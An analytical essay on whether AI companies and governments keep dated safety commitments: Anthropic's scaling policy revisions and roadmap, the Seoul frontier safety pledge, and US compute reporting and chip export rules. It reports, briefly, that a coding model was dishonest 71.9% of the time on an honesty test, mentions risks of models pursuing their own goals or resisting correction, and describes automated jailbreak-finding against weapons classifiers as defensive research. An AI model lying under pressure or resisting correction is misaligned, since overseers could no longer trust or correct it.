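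Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Its recent experience partly supports this. Version 2 required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but said that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

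Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and dropped the duty to write an affirmative case. As in May 2025, Anthropic relaxed a requirement when it was close to applying. The timing is weaker evidence of a motive here, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025.

### How strong the original promise was

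Karnofsky says the biggest change in version 3 is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Williams and Freund report that others think the original commitment was stronger than that phrase suggests.

Anthropic's own words support their view. In 2023 the company wrote of a "commitment to pause" and said it was adopting its protocols unilaterally. In version 3.0 it wrote that the previous policy had committed it to reducing risk to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description is hard to reconcile with the footnote in version 2, which allowed Anthropic to consider whether other developers would do the same.

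The text of version 2 was conditional, so invoking the footnote would not have broken the written commitment. But the 2023 clause was so narrow that ordinary competition could not have triggered it, and Anthropic's announcements presented the promise as firm. "Implied" seems too weak a word, especially for the first version. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, goes further in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

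Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic can revise its commitments whenever it likes. In a passage that a commenter quotes under Mowshowitz's post, he says this revision took a year of effort. He would like future changes to meet some resistance, though less than this one did, and to be judged on their merits rather than on the assumption that loosening a commitment is bad. Another commenter suggests that if revisions are already this slow, Anthropic could publicly commit to a procedure no slower than the one it follows in practice. Outsiders would then know what Anthropic had to do before changing the terms.

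Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the RSP, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give the public advance notice.

### Criticism and partial approval

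Williams and Freund first reacted to version 3.0 rather negatively and became more positive as they studied it. They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment will not have the same effect. They worry about this less than other critics do because they already doubted Anthropic would pause.

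They also expect the change to affect other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. These companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding the roadmap and Risk Reports. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky did not think sufficient regulation looked likely.

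Some of their suggestions would put little burden on Anthropic. The company could promise a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Neither depends on what rivals do, so the collective action argument doesn't justify refusing.

They defend the new policy by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have left it behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company will not follow.

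I find this fairly persuasive as an argument against an empty promise. It is weaker if the promise might have led Anthropic to pause, or to build safeguards faster to avoid pausing. The ASL-3 episode suggests that Anthropic did build safeguards faster for that reason.

Williams and Freund also welcome Anthropic's reports on models it uses internally but has not released, and the fact that it did not lower any existing safeguard. Karnofsky thinks it helps that Risk Reports cannot block a release, because their authors then have less reason to play down what they find. But somebody still has to decide whether an argument for safety is strong enough. Mowshowitz points out that for Anthropic's models this will presumably be Anthropic, and says he would not trust other companies to judge their own arguments. He also sees a difficulty in letting governments decide, since they could use a veto over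 releases as leverage.

### The promises that depend on competitors

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic sets out what it will do in response to its competitors. In version 3.4, two of the three promises apply only to "highly capable" models, so their scope depends on the definition of that term.

A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. That happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if progress normally multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, Anthropic would look for a factor of 81 (9 x 9).

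Anthropic has changed this definition twice since February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed much. Suppose a shortage of chips would have halved the pace of progress, but help from AI brings it back to normal. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without that help, which is enough for version 3.1, but it is no faster than before, so it doesn't meet the added condition in version 3.4. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might well stay steady. The company may be right, but the change also means that its promises take effect later.

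One of Anthropic's promises applies if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The policy does not define a significant lead. Delaying also tends to end the obligation to delay, because competitors catch up in the meantime. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to make its models safe, it would be free to proceed before it had finished. The obligation begins only if there is clear evidence, but a change in Anthropic's own belief is enough to end it.

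Anthropic also promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and to delay its own work until it does. This promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If even one of these competitors cannot, the promise does not apply.

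| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Match them, and delay if necessary |
| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |
| The evidence is unclear | Use its best judgment |

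Mowshowitz thinks the most likely situation is that Anthropic has a close competitor with weaker safeguards, and he expects that Anthropic would then proceed. If Anthropic justifies proceeding largely by the risks that others already create, the policy requires it to publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it did to encourage regulation. The board and the trustees must approve the report. Their power to refuse makes this more than a duty to explain, but the policy never obliges them to use it.

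The remaining promise applies to all models. If there is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so. This promise is the easiest of the three to trigger because only one competitor needs to have a better safeguard. Anthropic would still need to know how well the safeguard works and what it cost, and companies rarely publish that information.

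Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it, and the company paused some training later in 2026.

### The dated goals and what happened to them

The Frontier Safety Roadmap replaces some of the pressure the old thresholds provided. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. It promises to report whether it achieves them and to try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot achieve it.

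Many of the dates reflect Anthropic's forecast that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic wanted most of its original goals done by then. It also published how confident it was of meeting some of them. For example, it was highly confident of finishing a report on data retention, but only moderately confident of building an automated system for finding jailbreaks.

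The table draws on the current roadmap and on Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier wording. As of 24 November 2026, the latest entry in the roadmap's log was dated 19 October.

| Goal | First target date | Change | Outcome by 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Met, according to a log entry of 2 April; two projects started |
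| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Met early, on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Phase 1 of a mock secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed on completion | Declared achieved |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared met on 8 July |
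| Uphold Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave | 1 October 2026 | Reworded on 10 July | Retired on 19 October, partly undone |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | None | Met early, on 6 October |
| Propose how governments can support evaluators inside companies | 15 December 2026 | Added on 19 October | Pending |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | None | Pending |
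| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | None | Pending |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Added on 19 October | Pending |
| Complete most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added on 19 October | Pending |

The jailbreak goal has the clearest result. Anthropic aimed to match or beat everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find ways around its classifiers. It ran its automated system on eight questions from the bounty against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

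The result does not fully cover the original goal, which also included chemical weapons. Comparing the best attack on each question also does not show which side found a wider variety of jailbreaks. Anthropic has not yet published the fuller account it plans. Still, the company had only moderate confidence on this research problem, and it finished almost three months early.

For the security research project, Anthropic planned to simulate on a small scale what its work would be like under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. The first phase was an inventory of what this would require and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the deadline by four and a half months and moved the staff and resources to its broader list of security improvements, which it thought would do more good. It also said that early discussions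 had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two.

By October Anthropic had built prototype environments and an inventory of controls, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The goal may therefore have kept it working on a project it had come to doubt. But it set aside the matching physical security controls in favour of other work. Its update describes prototypes for measuring lost productivity but does not mention a finished analysis of costs and timelines.

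In the other security project, Anthropic wanted a way to prove that an output came from a particular set of model weights, so that it would notice if an attacker had altered a model. The prototype now checks real traffic and has caught one harmless error. Anthropic renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because there are several ways to get high assurance and it thinks the old name was too narrow. Someone who expected a proof might consider high assurance a lower standard.

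Anthropic came closest to missing its goal on Claude's Constitution. It tried checking a representative sample of its training data against the Constitution, as planned, but found nothing that its existing reviews had missed and stopped doing it routinely. It also admitted that it had tested its safety arguments less thoroughly than planned. It reports that all its recent assessments include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The original aim was for interpretability to reveal things that tests of behaviour did not, but Anthropic did not address in its update whether it has. The company retired the goal eighteen days after the target date, while it considers which alignment goals work best.

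Under this goal, Anthropic had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it moved the start of the 90 days to the deployment of a model trained on the new version. If Anthropic revised the text on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 June, publication would have been due at the beginning of April under the old wording and at the end of August under the new one. Anthropic described this change as a clarification. It plans to keep the 90-day rule even though it has since retired the goal.

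### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's record on its goals is much easier to follow than OpenAI's record on its compute pledge. The original wording, dates and reasons for each change are public, and the company disclosed without being asked that its physical security work was incomplete and its testing limited. It has not marked any goal as missed, but a reader can compare the February text with the October update and conclude that the Constitution goal was partly missed.

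Independent copies of the page are still useful because the archive is not an exact record of what visitors saw. In a copy from May 2026, Anthropic (2026) gives 15 September as one of the target dates for the security projects, but the log on the same page gives 30 September. Anthropic corrected the date in July and said it was a typing error, which fits the log. The archive contains only the corrected date.

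Several entries in the log do not show whether Anthropic was on time. A week after the policy proposals were due, Anthropic recorded them as complete but did not give the date it published them. It also did not say when it decided what to do after the first phase of the security project, a decision due within two weeks of finishing that phase.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the roadmap whether the security prototypes work or how good the data retention report is. The company withholds parts of the roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. This is reasonable for security measures, but it often makes claims about security the hardest to check. All full-time employees, the board and the trustees can read the complete version. An employee who thinks a grade is wrong can report it anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff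 from raising safety concerns.

Outside checks are more limited. About once a year, Anthropic must have a third party review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were any good. Risk Reports must list missed goals and changes to the roadmap. A report requires outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need, or if the trustees ask for a review. Williams and Freund describe the result as Anthropic grading its own homework. A paid reviewer with access to the unredacted roadmap could check a sample of finished goals without publishing any secrets.

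Anthropic also decides which goals to set next. After the data retention report, it chose not to set another dated goal, reasoning that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. That may be true, but it seems to conflict with the argument that public dates help get difficult work done. Since October the roadmap has had no dated goal for alignment, one of its four main areas. The roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits among the things Anthropic expects to have in place by the time AI can automate research.

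Meeting some of the pending goals would prove more than meeting others. Anyone will be able to see whether the proposal on evaluators appeared by 15 December 2026. Anthropic can meet the January goal on the pace of AI development either by publishing a framework or by explaining why it decided not to. Automated investigations will at first cover only possible cyber attacks on some products. The internal monitoring goal is officially titled "Moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state", which partial progress could satisfy.

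## The 2024 Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks by February 2025

On 21 May 2024, during a summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Unlike the dates Anthropic chooses for itself and can move alone, this deadline applied to rivals in several countries, so their responses are easy to compare.

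### What the companies promised

The pledge has three intended outcomes: companies manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, are accountable for doing so, and are open about it with outsiders, including governments. Most of the detail in the text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), concerns the first outcome. A company has to assess risks throughout a model's life and set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It should explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. It also has to describe how it will keep risks below them and what it will do if it can't. "In the extreme", the signatories commit not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation would keep the risk below the threshold.

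The pledge combines a dated commitment to publish a safety framework with an undated commitment to hold back any model that reaches the company's own threshold. Companies may define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one.

Companies have a lot of room to loosen their frameworks. Under the text, their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve if the companies explain the changes publicly. On a literal reading, a company could revise even the promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy, as long as it published its reasons. On a stricter reading, a company may change how it keeps risk below a threshold but must still keep it there. The text includes no arbiter for this question and no penalty for a breach.

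Governments might have limited this freedom by agreeing on common risk thresholds for frontier AI. At the end of the same summit, 27 nations promised to work on them, according to the UK government. The companies did not have to wait for these common thresholds, and each wrote its own.

### Who published, and when

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, almost nine months after the pledge. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, recorded four more signatories on 7 February, bringing the total to 20.

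| Record | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework by mid-2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | |
| Published a new framework around the summit | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft | |
| Had a framework by METR's first count after the summit | Cohere, Naver | Magic |
| Published a draft for the summit and a finished version in August 2025 | xAI | |
| Published a framework by March 2025, apparently just after the summit | | Nvidia |
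| Published a related document that METR does not count | IBM, Samsung | |
| Had no framework in METR's count of December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Nine of the first 16 companies had a finished framework by the summit or within a few weeks after it. Three of them had one by mid-2024, so they needed little extra work to meet the deadline.

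Published totals vary because people count different things. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed 11 frameworks soon after the summit, including xAI's draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 in March, after Nvidia published one, and still counted 12 in its December edition. METR counts only policies for managing severe risks from AI, so it mentions separately IBM's summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework for AI that runs on devices. Including those two documents would bring the total to 14.

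According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives a total of 12, but it covers companies that published or updated a framework at any time in 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, gave a much lower figure. It assessed what the frameworks contained as well as whether they existed, and reported on 19 February that ten of the first 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge.

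The pledge covers only frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Some of the companies without a framework could argue that they had fallen behind and so had nothing to assess. But the promise to publish by the summit has no exception for companies that had fallen behind, and they could have met it by publishing a short document on what they would do if they caught up.

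### xAI's draft and its dates

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how little a company could publish and still have something to point to on the day. In a draft dated 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) said it expected the framework to apply to future models "not currently in development". That excluded everything it was then selling or building. It promised an updated version within three months.

The draft had a table of tests with a threshold for each, but xAI had written the thresholds as "X%" and added only examples. The example for a test of practical virology skills was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test in their own specialities, and the best language models had already reached 35.4%. On all four tests where xAI listed an existing model's score, the example threshold was below that score. If adopted, these thresholds would have been demanding, because a model would have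 had to refuse many of the questions to stay under them.

Ten days later xAI reissued the draft with a new date and the same three-month promise, so the update was due on either 10 May or 20 May. The Midas Project used the earlier date, and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported on 14 May that the company had missed it. xAI missed the later date too. In July it released Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading developers normally publish (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

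The finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, more than six months after the summit and three months after the later of the two dates. xAI now set two numerical limits for deployment. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

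The first limit is arguably better than the ones in the draft, since it measures what users can get out of the model instead of what the model knows. The second repeats the draft's example, and a model that lies 49% of the time would meet it. xAI dropped the draft's limits on how much a model values power or resists correction, and said it planned to add more thresholds later.

Some of the wording also became weaker. In its February draft, xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. In the final version in August, it wrote that it "may notify" them if it decided this was warranted. xAI also wrote in the draft that it would temporarily shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely, but in the final version it wrote only that it may do so.

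A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, according to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The passage in the August text that sets the limit makes no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had a rate of 49%.

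This is a clearer failure than the missed dates. A framework published six months late can still constrain later releases, but this one did not stop the first release that exceeded its limit.

### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the 12 policies in March and December 2025, looking for the same elements each time. Four of them bear directly on the Seoul promises:

| Element | Policies with it, March 2025 | Policies with it, December 2025 |
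|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

In March, the only element on METR's list that every company had included was a process for updating the policy. Only six companies had capability thresholds and both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same six had them in December. The pledge allows other kinds of threshold, so a policy without capability thresholds is not necessarily a breach. It is harder to excuse leaving out a halting condition, because the signatories had explicitly promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain.

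The Midas Project was stricter. It judged the written policies and, where it had evidence, how companies carried them out. Its best grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. It found that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete across the industry, including at OpenAI and Microsoft. It also put Meta among the companies that had not met the whole pledge, although METR credits Meta with all three elements. Both can be right, because METR records whether a policy has an element and Midas also judges its quality. But the letter grades are one advocacy group's opinion and are less informative than the specific gaps it identified.

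Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, even though the Seoul text required something similar, thresholds of intolerable risk. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

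These scores don't show that companies broke the pledge, because the criteria are stricter than the pledge and come from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues also scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. Perhaps their most useful result is that a company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

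They also found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. If two developers each consider only how much danger a new model adds to what the other already offers, each can justify a slightly more dangerous release than the last. Total risk can then rise a long way without either developer finding any step unacceptable.

Some frameworks were openly conditional. In its February 2025 update, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". The Seoul text has no such conditions. If a company promises governments that it will hold back a dangerous model, a framework that makes this depend on its rivals weakens the promise, even if it is published on time.

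### Following the frameworks and weakening them

The signatories also promised to follow their own policies and to report publicly what their models can do. These promises have no deadline, but each new model release tests whether the signatories keep them. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a key safety report, apparently violating its promises to the US government and at international summits.

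Gallagher describes two disputes from February 2026 in which a company's own reading of its framework decided the outcome. In one, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said this classification required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The company said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

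Google, meanwhile, upgraded the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied, then that Google had run additional ones, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. Google may well have run them, but it published no results, so nobody outside the company could check. No independent body could settle the matter before the release in either case.

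The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as they approached their danger thresholds. Some cited conditions that depended on competitors. METR had found that six companies, including these four, had a full set of thresholds and halting conditions, so the changes affected the part of the Seoul pledge where compliance had been strongest.

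For the index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Grades for the safety frameworks alone were lower than a reader might expect two years after Seoul:

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | D- |
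| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F |

Almost 16 months after the deadline, the institute reported that Z.ai still had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Signing seems to have made little difference at the bottom of the table, where two signatories did no better than the two companies that had not signed.

The grades average the reviewers' personal judgments, and the reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to discount the letter grades more than the finding about pause pledges, which readers can check by comparing old and new policies. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that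 publish their model weights, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. A developer that releases weights has more reason to set its thresholds beforehand, since it cannot take the weights back.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 had no deadline, so they suggest how companies act without one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on those commitments. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%.

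The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average score was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. Wang and colleagues scored only what companies had publicly disclosed, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get zero. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. Most had therefore disclosed too little for the public to tell whether they had kept or broken this promise.

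The Seoul deadline did better than the White House promises at getting companies to put plans in writing. Of the 12 frameworks METR examined in March 2025, 11 included measures to protect model weights. The comparison is loose because the two groups of companies differ, and describing a plan is easier than giving evidence of having carried it out. Still, the Seoul pledge had a deadline, unlike the White House promises, so outsiders could name the companies that missed it.

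### What the shared deadline achieved

Publications clustered around the summit. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from Paris during the summit, lists new frameworks from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, an update from Google DeepMind and a progress report from OpenAI. METR counted three policies in its August 2024 report and 12 in March 2025, and five of the nine additions are on Wildeford's list. The total then stopped growing, and by December METR had not counted a framework from any signatory that lacked one in March.

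This pattern is consistent with the deadline having caused companies to publish. Some would probably have written a framework eventually, but five would be unlikely to publish within the same few days without it. After the deadline passed, it seems to have had little effect on the companies that missed it.

A common date also makes publishing easier for each company, because none has to be the only one exposing its policy to criticism. Another possible benefit, according to Wildeford, is that a practice many companies adopt can become a standard for the rest, because courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether one was negligent. A dozen frameworks published under one pledge are better evidence of a common practice than two or three. But Wildeford also warns that companies can withdraw from voluntary promises with few immediate consequences, and that public pressure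 works only if governments and the public are paying attention.

It is hard to tell whether those at the Paris summit paid enough attention to the pledge. Britain had called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, while France called its own the AI Action Summit and made safety less central. This probably had little effect on the frameworks published that week, which companies must have written beforehand. It could have mattered more for companies that came without a framework, because a summit devoted to safety would have been an obvious occasion to ask them why. Their silence for the rest of the year is consistent with this lack of pressure, but also with their never having planned to publish or no longer considering themselves frontier developers.

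Companies made later revisions for a different reason. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. xAI reissued its framework on 30 December 2025 and stated that it complied with California's new law. The version in xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June.

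## Deadlines in US executive orders and chip export rules

US presidents and the Commerce Department have set AI deadlines that, unlike the Seoul deadline, have legal force, but the executive branch can withdraw them without asking Congress. In October 2023 President Biden ordered his Commerce Secretary to make developers report very large training runs, and in January 2025 the department capped exports of AI chips to most countries. President Trump revoked the reporting order on his first day in office, and his administration stopped the export caps two days before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump gave federal agencies 90 days to start acting against state AI laws, and they missed every deadline that fell on the ninetieth day.

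### Executive Order 14110 and the 10^26 threshold

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it the first "living example" of a compute threshold. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from owners of very large computing clusters and from companies that were developing certain powerful models or showed an intent to (Federal Register, 2023). The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Because the duty did not need a new statute, it could be created and removed quickly.

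| What a company had to report | Level that triggered the duty |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data centre | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second, with fast internal networking |

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations a second, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the general-model threshold of 10^26 operations. Such a cluster would need about 320,000 A100 chips. The threshold for biology models is a thousand times lower than the one for general models, presumably because a small specialised model can still be dangerous.

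These levels were provisional. They applied until Commerce wrote technical conditions of its own, which it then had to update regularly.

Developers had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harmful things. Official guidance on those tests was not due until July 2024. Until then, companies had to submit the results of any tests they had run on a few dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, so a company that had run none had nothing to submit. The reporting section didn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model, whatever the tests showed.

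The 90-day deadline bound the Secretary of Commerce, and companies did not have to report until the Secretary told them to. The order also gave Commerce 90 days to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. This deadline was weaker, because an agency can meet it with a draft rule that never takes effect.

Probably no developer finished a general model above 10^26 while the order was in force. Epoch AI estimates that the first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. Developers may still have had to file reports, because the duty covered planned and ongoing training, and xAI probably began work on Grok-3 before the revocation. But the order did not require Commerce to publish the reports or even say how many it had received, so it gave outsiders no way to check whether any developer had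 reported a model.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The threshold had lasted less than 15 months and ended just before it would have started to cover finished models.

### How the AI Diffusion rule capped exports

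A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework divided the world into close allies, countries such as China and Russia that could expect to be refused chips, and about 120 countries in between. It capped the number of advanced chips each country in this middle group could import from 2025 to 2027.

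The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the limits in advanced GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI models:

| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 close allies and partners | None |
| Any country in between | 50,000 GPUs |
| The same country after signing an agreement with the US | Up to 100,000 |
| A small buyer | About 1,700 without a licence, outside the country cap |
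| A vetted company operating in one country | 320,000 over two years, outside the country cap |
| A vetted company from a close ally | Up to 7% of its worldwide AI capacity placed in other countries, outside the country cap |

The cap was therefore much looser than the headline number. One vetted company could import more than six times its country's allowance, and thirty unrelated small buyers could together import 51,000 chips a year without using any of that allowance.

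The legal text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), states the cap as 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Divided among 50,000 chips, the cap allows 15,800 TPP per chip, about the rating of an Nvidia H100. For 16-bit operations, the cap is roughly 4.9 x 10^19 operations a second, half the cluster size in Biden's reporting order. A country that put all its chips in one place could reach 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks at full speed.

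A fixed cap on chips becomes stricter as training runs grow. If the largest runs grew 5x a year from early 2025, they would be about a hundred times bigger by the end of 2027, and the same chips would take more than six years to complete one. BIS planned to review the caps every year for later periods but published no figures beyond 2027.

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, using a threshold that moved automatically. It exempted any model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best model whose weights were already public. Restricting a model achieves little if anyone can download an equally good one. The weakness of this threshold is that someone has to decide which models are equally good. The rule relied on an average of common benchmarks, and a developer who was unsure could ask BIS for a ruling.

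### What happened before 15 May 2025

Companies had 120 days from publication, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet some security requirements for data centres. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says the agency wanted to give industry predictability through a "three-year roadmap". But the officials who wrote the roadmap would be in charge for only another week, so all the compliance deadlines fell under their successors.

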